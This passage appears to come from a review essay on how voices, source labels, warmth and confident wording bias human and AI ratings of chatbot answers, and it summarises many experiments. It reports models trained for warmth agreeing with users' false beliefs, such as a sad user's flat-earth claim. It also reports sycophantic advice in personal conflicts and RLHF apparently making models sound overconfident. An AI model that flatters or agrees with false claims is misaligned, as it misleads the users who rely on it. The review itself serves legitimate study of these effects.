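| First set | Higher-pitched female voice (Serena) | 26.1 | 0.154 |
| Second set | Text | 31.9 | 0.085 |
| Second set | Original voice, conversation in text | 19.0 | 0.173 |
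| Second set | Original voice, conversation in one voice | 16.5 | 0.032 |
| Second set | Original voice, conversation in two voices | 29.1 | 0.069 |

The male voice and Serena produced gaps much like those of the original voice, so the smaller gap in audio is not specific to one voice. Chatterbox's gap fell between those for speech and text and did not differ significantly from either. Its expressiveness may not be the reason, since it also spoke faster than the other voices. Listeners thought Serena sounded much worse than the original voice, which may be why they rated the answers it read less consistently.

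The smaller effect of length in audio did not hold for every voice. Extra length helped more with Chatterbox than in text, and much less with the male voice. With so few listeners, these differences could be chance, but they are another reason to be cautious about the claim that audio reduces the preference for long answers.

Hearing the conversation in two voices brought the gap back almost to its size in text. The increase over the original set-up just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .053). If the increase is real, the small gap in the original set-up came partly from combining a written conversation with spoken answers. The group that heard one voice throughout had an even smaller gap, but 10 of its 22 members hardly moved the slider from one answer to the next, so their results are weak evidence of how the answers compared.

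In all these experiments, the same voice read both answers to a prompt, so raters could not have preferred one answer because its voice was more appealing. To test whether a voice can affect raters' choices, researchers have to give the competing answers different voices.

### When the competing voices differ

Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026) compared synthesized voices in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, using 120 lines that actors had improvised as customer-service staff. Six commercial systems, each with eight voices, spoke the lines over a simulated telephone connection. The 455 listeners heard two systems at a time say the same words. Half judged which sounded more like a real person, and the other half said which they would rather talk to.

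The two questions produced different rankings. Listeners judged a system from the company Rime more human than an average system 68% of the time, but would rather talk to it only 49% of the time. In a second experiment, listeners judged the synthetic voice more human than the actor's recording in 19% of comparisons, but would rather talk to it in 36%. The most popular system did about as well as the actors, at 49%.

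When people were asked whom they would rather talk to, their preferences also varied between voices from the same system, about three-quarters as much as between systems. Listeners tended to favour faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses, and those who chose a conversation partner also favoured more variation in pitch. The voices differed in other ways too, so these correlations may not be causal.

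An arena for voice assistants could therefore reward a model for its voice. When the wording is the same, listeners would rather talk to the ElevenLabs system than to an average one 61% of the time, an advantage of about 0.45 in log-odds. We do not know how much of that advantage would remain if listeners judged which answer was more accurate or helpful.

Other research suggests that a speech system's ranking depends on both how it sounds and the text it is given to read. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a large comparison of synthetic speech in Indian languages, expressiveness and intelligibility best predicted which system listeners preferred overall. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025) used an AI judge and found that changing a system's voice affected its win rate most on emotional and other expressive material, and least on tests of pronunciation.

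The largest reported effect of a voice comes from a study of deliberate manipulation, *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested female synthetic voices in Mandarin with 36 people. In a question-answering task, an authoritative voice raised the share who selected a false target answer from 22.7% to 77.3%. In a shopping task, the share who selected the target rose from 2.9% to 61.7%. The sample was small, and some participants may have taken the emphatic delivery as a hint about which option the researchers wanted. But if even part of the effect is real, a voice can affect which statements people accept as well as which speaker they like.

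### Human-like voices and advice

A voice may make an AI system seem more trustworthy without making people more likely to follow its advice. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to diagnose imaginary patients from short descriptions of their symptoms. Participants chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. They then heard a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, that agreed or disagreed with their choice, and chose again. Everyone did this eight times, four with a human-like voice and four with a flat, machine-like one. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, so the advice was the same in either voice.

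Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the recommendation disagreed with them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by almost one point on a seven-point scale, while disagreement hardly changed it. Participants rated the human-like voice as warmer and more trustworthy than the other voice, and equally competent, but the voice had no significant effect on their choices, confidence or the time they took.

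The effect of agreement on confidence differed between the voices by only 0.05 points, a fairly precise estimate (95% confidence interval −0.33 to 0.24). The results for changed diagnoses are much less precise and do not rule out a sizeable difference. The human-like voice included breaths and hesitations such as "ähm", which may have made it sound less certain and cancelled out some of the benefit of sounding human.

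The contrast with Zhang and colleagues may come partly from the styles they tested, since a warm, hesitant voice is very different from an authoritative one. The tasks also differed, and people who had already committed to a diagnosis had their own view to weigh against the advice.

### Personality, expressiveness, gender and accent

Hackney, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Personality in Human-Agent Interactions*, also found that a voice can be more likeable without seeming more intelligent. They cloned the voices of an extraverted man, an introverted man, an extraverted woman and an introverted woman, and had each clone read the same five-minute passage about burnout at work. Each of the 146 participants heard two voices of the same sex, but the researchers compared only the ratings of the first voice each person heard, so that one voice could not influence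 opinions of the next.

On a five-point scale, listeners gave the extraverted woman's voice 3.35 for likeability and the introverted woman's 2.79 (p = .008). The women's intelligence ratings, 3.63 and 3.41, did not differ significantly, and neither did the men's ratings on either measure. In an earlier study of the same four voices, *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026), listeners could tell which woman was extraverted but not which man. Because there was only one speaker of each kind, the women's results may reflect some difference between their voices other than extraversion.

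Listeners can find a more expressive voice less suitable. In *EmojiVoice* (Tuttösí, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), 24 people watched a robot help someone with a coffee machine, following the same script in three voices. On a ten-point scale, they rated the most expressive voice 7.42 for expressiveness and 5.25 for suitability. They rated a pleasant voice with less variety 5.71 for expressiveness and 6.96 for suitability. Everyone heard the pleasant voice last, so the order may have raised its scores, as it did for the second answer in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. In a storytelling task, the more varied voice made a better impression.

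Listeners may also apply gender stereotypes. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) cites experiments by Duan and colleagues in which vocal cues alone led people to make stereotyped judgments of a computer's competence and expertise. If a company gives one model a male voice and another a female voice, the preference data could reflect those stereotypes. Giving both models the same voice would prevent this in a direct comparison.

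There is less evidence about the accent of an AI voice. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) instead changed the accent and apparent gender of the user's voice while keeping the words the same. The AI systems' responses varied in length and in how well they addressed the request. Two raters who ask a voice assistant the same question in different accents may therefore be judging answers of different quality.

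## Source labels, names and personalities

A source label tells raters who or what wrote a text. Researchers can test its effect by showing people the same text under different labels.

### The same passage by a human or by AI

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested how source labels affect judgments of literary style. Their material came from *Exercises in Style* (1947), in which the French writer Raymond Queneau retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 of these retellings in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version in the same 30 styles. A group of 556 people each compared five pairs of passages in 2025 and chose the one in each pair that better matched the named style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect.

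Some people saw the passages marked only "A" and "B", and they chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. Others saw correct labels, which credited one passage to Queneau and his translator and described the other as AI-generated. They chose GPT-4's version 47.8% of the time. For the remaining participants, the researchers swapped the labels, so that GPT-4's passage appeared under Queneau's name. Its share rose to 61.5%. Haverals and Martin define attribution bias as the difference between the two labelled groups:

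attribution bias = 61.5% − 47.8% = 13.7 percentage points

Both groups read the same passages, so the quality of the writing cannot explain the difference. Swapping the two labels shifts the log-odds of preferring a passage by about 0.56. Adding one pair of labels to unlabelled passages would have about half that effect, so if two passages were evenly matched, the one labelled as human would win about 57% of the time.

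The labels may also have made people decide faster. Participants took 115.7 seconds to choose without labels and about 90 seconds with them.

Part of the effect may come from Queneau's reputation, since the human label named a published author and the AI label named a chatbot. Haverals and Martin tested this by using plainer labels ("Human-authored" and "AI-authored") and by crediting one passage to "an award-winning AI". The bias remained about as large, but they ran these checks only on AI raters, so we don't know how much of the 13.7 points would remain if human raters saw the plainer labels.

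Source labels may have less effect when readers can check the text against a rule. In one exercise, a lipogram that banned the letter "e", GPT-4's attempt used the letter nine times. People chose it in 12 of 31 cases when it was labeled as AI and in 6 of 33 when it was labeled as human. The sample is too small to show that the human label made people less likely to choose it, but there is no sign that the label made them overlook the mistakes.

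### AI raters and an earlier experiment

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, so Haverals and Martin gave 13 models the same task. Without labels, the models chose GPT-4's passages 49.4% of the time. They chose them 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped labels, a bias of 34.3 percentage points. All 13 models showed a larger bias than the human raters.

In the Cockney exercise, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 cases when it had the AI label and in 35 of 39 when it had the human label. Their explanations also changed with the labels. They praised the phonetic spelling in Wright's translation when the labels were correct, but with the labels swapped, Claude Sonnet 4 called the same translation "nearly incomprehensible". The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they may not give the real reasons for the choices. Haverals and Martin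 suspect that the models learned the bias from human writing and human preference data, but they did not test this.

An earlier experiment found a much larger bias in people. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, compared human writing with text from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and Llama 3.1. The texts were rewritten Wikipedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. The researchers used the same three arrangements of labels and collected 16,200 judgments. The table shows how often raters in both studies chose the AI-written text.

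| Task and raters | No labels | Labelled as AI | Labelled as human | Attribution bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary style, people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 |
| Literary style, AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 |
| Rewriting, people | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 |
| Summaries, people | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 |
| Persuasion, people | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 |

(The gain of "over 30%" that Zhu and colleagues report in their abstract is a relative change. When human-written introductions gained a correct label, for example, their share rose from 48.8% to 64.8%, which is 16 points but about a third of the original share.)

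The bias may have been larger because the texts were so alike. A paragraph and its paraphrase say nearly the same thing, and the workers could not tell which was which, so the label may have been the most obvious difference between them. Queneau's experiments and GPT-4's imitations differ far more, so many readers probably had a clear preference that a label could not change. Some of the Mechanical Turk workers may also have skimmed the texts and chosen by the label. The researchers replaced any response that took less than 20 seconds, but skimming can take longer than that.

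### Does "human" help or does "AI" hurt?

In both experiments, whenever one text had the human label, the other had the AI label, so the choices cannot show whether people favoured human writing or marked down AI writing. To find out, researchers need scores for single texts and a group that sees no label.

For *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 short comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. They told different groups that a human had written all the comments, that AI had, or that the two had worked together, and told one group nothing about the source. In fact, people had written all the comments with AI assistance.

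At the end, participants rated the commenter from 1 to 5 on qualities such as competence, friendliness and helpfulness. Among the 415 people who remembered their label correctly, the average was 3.90 for "human", 3.14 for "AI" and 3.02 for no label. The averages for all 505 participants were almost the same (3.91, 3.15 and 3.11). Compared with no label, the human label raised the ratings and the AI label did not lower them. The full results are fairly precise and are consistent with an AI penalty of at most about 0.2 points.

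Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline described a similar pattern in 2023 as human favouritism rather than AI aversion. The pattern may not hold for every outcome. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, cite a study in which an AI label made political arguments less persuasive, but Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found no such reduction.

Showing no label may also affect ratings. When Nahar and colleagues later asked participants to rank the possible sources, 461 put "no source disclosure" last. People who saw no label may have guessed that AI wrote the comments, in which case their ratings would already include any penalty for AI.

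The human label raised the ratings of fallacious comments but made no significant difference to those of sound ones. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label, while sound comments averaged 3.77, 3.81 and 3.87 respectively. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was therefore 1.47 points without a label but only 0.42 with the human label.

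It is more likely that people examined the reasoning less closely when they trusted its source than that they simply liked human writing more. Such a preference should also have raised the scores of sound comments, which were well below the maximum. Those who thought a human had written the comments, with or without AI help, finished in 25 minutes on average, about three minutes sooner than the others.

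GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and their scores did not differ significantly between any two labels. All three rated sound comments 0.2 to 0.3 points lower with the AI label than with the human one, though, which is the direction Haverals and Martin found. The newer models may be less biased, or the task may matter, since the logic of an argument gives a rater more to check than literary style does. The models in the fallacy study also saw one comment at a time, while those in the style study saw both labels at once.

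### Labels for two AI answers

Most ordinary preference data compares two AI answers, so these experiments are only an indirect guide to it. If raters know that AI wrote both answers, any penalty or bonus for AI authorship cancels out. Attribution bias would matter more in a dataset that mixes AI and human answers, or in scores for single answers.

Names could still affect a choice between two AI answers if raters expect more from one company's model than from another's. A brand name can be a reasonable cue to quality, but its influence on votes would also give an advantage to a weak new model from a famous company. If a famous name had the same effect as the human label in the Queneau experiment, it would add about 0.28 to the log-odds of winning, or almost 50 points on a chess-style leaderboard. An arena that hides names until after the vote largely avoids the problem.

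The design that Haverals and Martin used would work for brands. Researchers would show raters the same two AI answers under two companies' names, swap the names for other raters and compare the results. Haverals and Martin ran a second experiment that used model names, but it cannot isolate the effect of a name. Fourteen AI raters judged passages by 14 models, each labelled with its true author or as human. The name changed along with the passage, so a model that did well may have benefited from its name or from better prose.

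A small change in how a label describes an AI system's role can have a large effect on ratings. Nahar and colleagues labeled the comments "human with AI assistance" for some people and "AI with human assistance" for others. Fallacious comments averaged 3.37 with the first label and 2.59 with the second. Participants tended to read the first as human ideas that AI had polished and the second as AI ideas that a human had checked. A company might therefore get different ratings for identical answers depending on whether it describes its chatbot as a tool that experts use or says that experts review the chatbot's answers.

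Claims of expertise may have less effect. Calling the AI author "award-winning" did not remove the AI raters' bias, though human raters might respond differently. A name or avatar can also imply a gender, which could lead people to apply stereotypes about competence, as Duan and colleagues' experiments with voices suggest.

### Identity and warmth in the wording

An AI system can also present a personality through its choice of words, without any label. This is harder to study because rewriting an answer in another style can change its content.

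Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, limited the problem by having the AI system suggest answers to factual questions. Participants watched two short videos and answered questions about details they had probably missed, such as the colour of a woman's watch. For each question, they could accept a suggestion or rely on their own memory. The suggestions were in standard American English for one video and in a style associated with the participant's own community for the other, either African American English (498 people) or queer slang (487 people).

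Speakers of African American English and speakers of queer slang both relied more on a system that used standard English than on one that talked as they did, contrary to what the researchers expected. Speakers of African American English also trusted the standard English version more and preferred it. Queer slang speakers had no significant preference between the two, although they felt a stronger sense of company with the version that used slang.

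This need not mean that people think less of answers in their own dialect. Some may have found it inappropriate for a machine to adopt the speech of a minority group. Others may have disliked a poor imitation, since earlier research found that language models have trouble writing African American English.

Warmth is a more common feature of chatbot personalities. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people had more than 2,000 interactions with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and, separately, competence. For the other half, they varied its cognitive empathy (recognising how someone feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). Participants discussed biology, American history,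 healthy living or relationships, and rated each version on seven-point scales.

| Change from minimal to maximal | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.53 |
| Competence | no significant effect | +2.31 | +3.02 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.87 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | no significant effect | no significant effect |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human and, to a lesser extent, more trustworthy and useful. Almost all of the benefit came from increasing warmth from minimal to medium. Appearing to share the user's feelings made the chatbot seem more human but no more useful.

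The instructions changed the content of the replies as well as their tone, so these are not pure presentation effects. A chatbot told to show minimal competence presumably gave worse answers and deserved its low scores. The warmer versions may also have given more relevant advice. Each person tried nine versions in one session, so the differences between them were probably more noticeable than in everyday use.

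### Do raters prefer human-like answers?

If warmth makes a chatbot seem more human and more useful, we might expect raters to choose human-like answers. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, found the opposite in existing preference data. They measured how human a text sounds with GPT-2, an early language model that can estimate how probable a piece of text is. Their score compares the probability of the text after "he said" or "she said" with its probability after "it said":

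score = log(probability after "he said" or "she said" / probability after "it said")

A greeting such as "Hello!" gets a positive score because people say it more often than things do, while computer code gets a negative one. The researchers applied the measure to more than 400,000 examples from preference and usage datasets, including PRISM and votes from Chatbot Arena. Among answers to the same prompt, the preferred ones tended to sound less human.

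In a follow-up study, people said that pleasantries such as "happy to help" made answers longer and less informative. They also found it misleading when a chatbot claimed to imagine a feeling. The researchers then trained a model to sound less human, and raters preferred its answers partly because they gave more information in the same space.

Tone and preference are only correlated in the datasets, since the competing answers also differed in content. Human-like wording can also add other cues. In one of the paper's examples, the very human-like reply is cheerful and says it is "pretty sure" of the capital of Malawi, while the less human-like version simply states the answer. A rater who prefers the plain version might object to the friendliness or to the doubt. The score also uses only the first 300 characters of an answer, so an opening pleasantry can strongly affect it.

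The results can be reconciled with those of Kadambi and colleagues, whose participants gained little from warmth beyond the medium level. Ordinary chatbots may already be about that warm, in which case making one friendlier would add words without making it seem more useful. The type of rating may also matter, since someone who has just had a conversation about a relationship may value warmth more than someone comparing two answers side by side.

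### Warmer models made more mistakes

If raters did reward warmth, training on their preferences could affect more than tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of training models to be warmer. They rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations in a warmer style and trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to produce similar replies. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the rewriting instructions, which were to show empathy, offer reassurance and use an informal tone while keeping every factual detail the same.

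The warmer models nevertheless made more factual errors. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points, though Ibrahim and colleagues give a range of 10 to 30 points in their abstract. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so this was a large change for the more accurate ones.

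The difference grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness. It was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, because the warmer models agreed with it more often. In one example, a user who felt down said the Earth was flat. The original model corrected the user, while the warm one offered sympathy and agreed.

Several checks suggest that warmth itself was responsible for the increase in errors. The researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the error rates of these cold versions ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase only to 6.99 points. Four of the five warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable.

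The training examples were meant to change only how the replies were presented, but they also changed the models' factual claims. Ibrahim and colleagues had predicted this because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others. A language model trained on human writing may have learned to associate warmth with not contradicting people. The researchers also found signs of a trade-off between warmth and accuracy when they only instructed models to be warmer, without further training. The warm chatbots that Kadambi and colleagues tested may therefore have been less accurate, even though people found them more useful.

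Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models directly for warmth, without using raters' preferences. Their results show the harm that rewarding warmth could do, but not that ordinary preference data rewards warmth. The datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined suggest that raters often choose the less human-like answer.

The risk may come more from agreement than from friendly wording. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 2,405 people that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. AI advice that took the user's side in a personal conflict made people less willing to repair the relationship, yet they preferred and trusted the assistants that gave it. Training on such preferences could reward a model for agreeing with its users even if raters cared little about its tone.

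## Confident wording and missed errors

Assertiveness is how confident an answer's wording sounds, whether or not the answer is right. In the second half of the study whose attention checks revealed an apparent halo effect, Hosking and colleagues tested whether assertiveness makes raters miss errors.

### Making models sound sure or unsure

The researchers asked five language models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to advice. In some prompts, they also told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it did not know the topic, or to be authoritative and persuasive. In others, they asked for simple words, as if for a child, or for technical language, as if from an expert. Raters saw the answers but not these style instructions.

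The experiment produced 1,500 answers and 7,200 annotations, including quality checks. One group of raters scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The groups had to be separate because looking for errors affects people's overall opinion of an answer. In the first half of the study, raters' quality scores tracked errors more closely if they had just checked for those errors.

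The second group looked for seven kinds of error and could use Google or Wikipedia to check facts. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, so they had little reason to check thoroughly.

A model told to sound knowledgeable might actually make fewer mistakes, so fewer reported errors in assertive answers would not prove that raters were biased. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. They measured the bias as the difference between the error rate that raters reported and the rate from this check. The table shows the results for factual errors.

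| Hidden instruction | Raters' error rate | Authors' error rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16.1 |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5.4 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22.3 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 19.9 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14.3 |

Raters reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, although the authors found about twice as many errors in these as in the cautious ones. Even if every error that raters marked was real, they missed about nine in ten of the errors in the assertive answers.

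Raters marked fewer errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, even though the assertive answers contained more. If raters had overlooked the same share of errors in both, the gap would still have grown, but they would have marked more errors in the assertive answers.

The pattern was similar when an answer misrepresented something in the request, as when a summary changed the facts of a news story. The gap was 6.0 points for cautious answers and 16.7 for assertive ones. Complex language had less influence on judgments of fact. Raters reported factual errors about equally often in simple and complex answers, though the complex ones contained fewer. However, raters overlooked more repetition in complex answers.

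### Weaknesses of the comparison

The authors' error rates are a questionable standard for judging the raters. The authors knew what the experiment was testing and could tell from reading an answer whether it sounded confident. If they checked assertive answers more suspiciously, they would have found more errors in them, making the raters' bias look larger. They acknowledge that their ratings are not strictly unbiased.

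They also checked few answers of each kind. Their percentages correspond to 14 factual errors in 57 assertive answers, 6 in 48 cautious answers, and 12 in 59 answers written without a style instruction. By a rough calculation, the gap for assertive answers is 17 points larger than for cautious ones, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 32. It is 6 points larger than for answers with no style instruction, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence that caution makes raters report more errors is therefore stronger than the evidence that extra assertiveness makes them report fewer.

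A smaller gap for cautious answers could mean that raters found more of the real errors, or that they marked correct statements as wrong because the model sounded unsure. Either would bring the error rate they reported closer to the authors', so the gap alone doesn't show that raters judged these answers more accurately. We would need to know which answers each group marked to tell the two explanations apart.

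The instructions also changed the content of the answers. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, one model's cautious answer included a disclaimer about its limited knowledge of the subject and explained how to make ordinary gin, while its assertive answer gave a recipe. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, and Hosking and colleagues suggest that these answers had fewer factual errors because they contained fewer factual claims.

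Refusals rose from 3.5% without a style instruction to 24% with the cautious one. The researchers left refusals out of the main analysis because raters found them hard to assess for other errors, so the remaining cautious answers may have been responses to easier requests. Including the refusals did not substantially change the conclusions, but it does not make the two sets of answers equivalent.

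Hosking and colleagues give good reason to suspect that confident wording leads raters to miss errors, but other features of the answers changed along with the wording, so their design cannot isolate its effect. A cleaner experiment would take finished answers with known errors and add or remove only phrases such as "certainly" and "I'm not sure".

### Do raters prefer assertive answers?

Overlooking an error is different from preferring the answer that contains it. Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality, and 0.53 between complexity and overall quality, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

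These correlations do not show that an assertive tone raises quality scores. Raters may instead find an answer more assertive because they think it is good, or a model may write more confidently on topics it handles well. Raters also scored how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and some of the answers were product descriptions, which are supposed to be persuasive.

The hidden instructions provide better evidence because the researchers chose which answers received them. The cautious instruction led to the lowest quality scores and the assertive one raised scores slightly, but the content of the answers again changed along with their wording.

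Factual errors may not lower an answer's score much even when someone notices them. In the first half of the study, Hosking and colleagues used the errors that one group marked in 900 answers to predict another group's quality scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the predicted score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller effects.

If raters reward assertiveness, RLHF could make models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality scores, while Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raised Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality.

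The evidence is weak because the models also differed in size, training data and developer. Cohere had also trained Command on human preference scores, using a method other than RLHF. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which is another reason to want an independent test comparing the same model before and after RLHF.

### Hedges and emphasis in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for signs of this preference in four datasets used to train an open-source reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They searched the texts for hedges and emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain".

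Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%, against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, hedged texts won 8% less often than emphatic ones and 9% less often than plain ones. Plain texts won 9% more often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty.

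The datasets cannot show whether the hedges caused the rejections. In the same paper, nine language models answered multiple-choice questions, and most prompts asked them to express their confidence. Emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. If hedged answers in the preference data were also worse, raters had a good reason to reject them. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so not all of its choices reflect human opinions.

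Zhou and colleagues then tested the reward model on questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" followed by only the opening of an answer. They also asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI system's answer that began that way or look it up themselves.

| Opening | Example | People who would rely on it | Average reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's" | 86.3% | 4.03 |
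| Emphatic | "I'm 100% certain it's" | 89.4% | 0.82 |
| Hedged | "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 9.5% | −1.86 |

People were about equally willing to rely on plain and emphatic openings, but the reward model scored plain ones much higher. The difference of 3.21 on the Bradley–Terry scale means that a plain opening would beat an emphatic one about 96% of the time. An emphatic opening would beat a hedged one about 94% of the time.

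These preferences are far stronger than those in the training data, where the differences between hedged, plain and emphatic texts were small. This may be because the openings contained no answer, so the reward model had nothing else to judge. In a complete response, accuracy and detail would also affect the score. The averages come from a single reward model, though later audits have tested others for overconfidence.

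### Are the two studies in conflict?

Hosking and colleagues found that raters gave assertive answers higher quality scores, while Zhou and colleagues found no preference for emphatic phrases. The results are mostly compatible because the researchers measured different things.

An answer can sound assertive without a phrase like "I'm certain". A recipe that just lists the steps sounds confident, though Zhou and colleagues would count it as plain. The trivia players in their study also treated plain statements as confident. Adding "I'm 100% certain" to a plain statement makes it sound little more confident, and may make it sound boastful or unnatural.

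In both studies, uncertain wording also had the clearest effect. The cautious instruction lowered quality more than the assertive one raised it, and the reward model gave hedged openings its lowest scores. Raters may therefore dislike signs of doubt without particularly liking signs of certainty.

A penalty for hedges could still make models emphatic. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to express confidence, those trained with RLHF used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while those without RLHF did the reverse. A model that has to express some level of confidence may use an emphatic phrase because it scores higher than a hedge, even if a plain statement would score higher than either.

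The two studies differ in that raters gave the assertive answers slightly higher quality scores than ordinary ones, while the reward model scored emphatic openings well below plain ones. These results don't contradict each other, because the assertive answers differed from the ordinary ones in more than phrasing, and the reward model scored only fragments.

### Does stated confidence help people find errors?

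A hedge that makes people doubt an answer helps them if the answer is wrong and harms them if it is right. To test whether hedges improve people's judgment, researchers need answers whose accuracy they already know. They can then measure discrimination, or how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person has more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

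*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 301 people judged how likely answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were to be right. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their judgments separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained information about reliability that the explanations did not convey.

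The researchers then varied both the confidence and the length of the explanations. The shortest versions gave only the answer, with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure" in front of it. Longer versions also gave reasons. People believed the answers more when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. But longer explanations did not help them find errors. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

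In this experiment, the researchers assigned confident and hedged wording without regard to whether an answer was likely to be right. To see whether wording that matched the model's internal confidence would help, they kept only the judgments in which it happened to match. In those judgments, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models.

This was a simulation, since nobody used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. Participants who also had to answer the questions did no better when the wording matched the model's confidence. They usually gave the model's answer and, when they changed it, rarely knew a better one. Raters comparing two answers have an easier job because they only need to recognise the better one.

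### Explanations, sources and well-placed hedges

Three newer experiments recorded how often people accepted right and wrong AI answers.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

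In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Few participants could solve the problems, and they were offered a small bonus for each correct judgment. Different groups of 25 people saw the answer alone, an explanation of why it was right, or arguments on both sides.

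In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 210 people read exchanges in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle pieces to place. Most participants could not see the board and had to judge from the model's messages whether it had chosen the right piece. The researchers added a precise description of the piece to some messages, and they also added a hedge to some of the messages with descriptions.

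| Experiment | What people received | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| | Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| | Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| | Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
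| | Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Poelitz and colleagues | Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.7 |
| | With description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 21.5 |
| | With description, and hedges on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37.3 |
| | With description, and hedges based on the model's uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10.0 |

(The first two differences are negative because the researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.)

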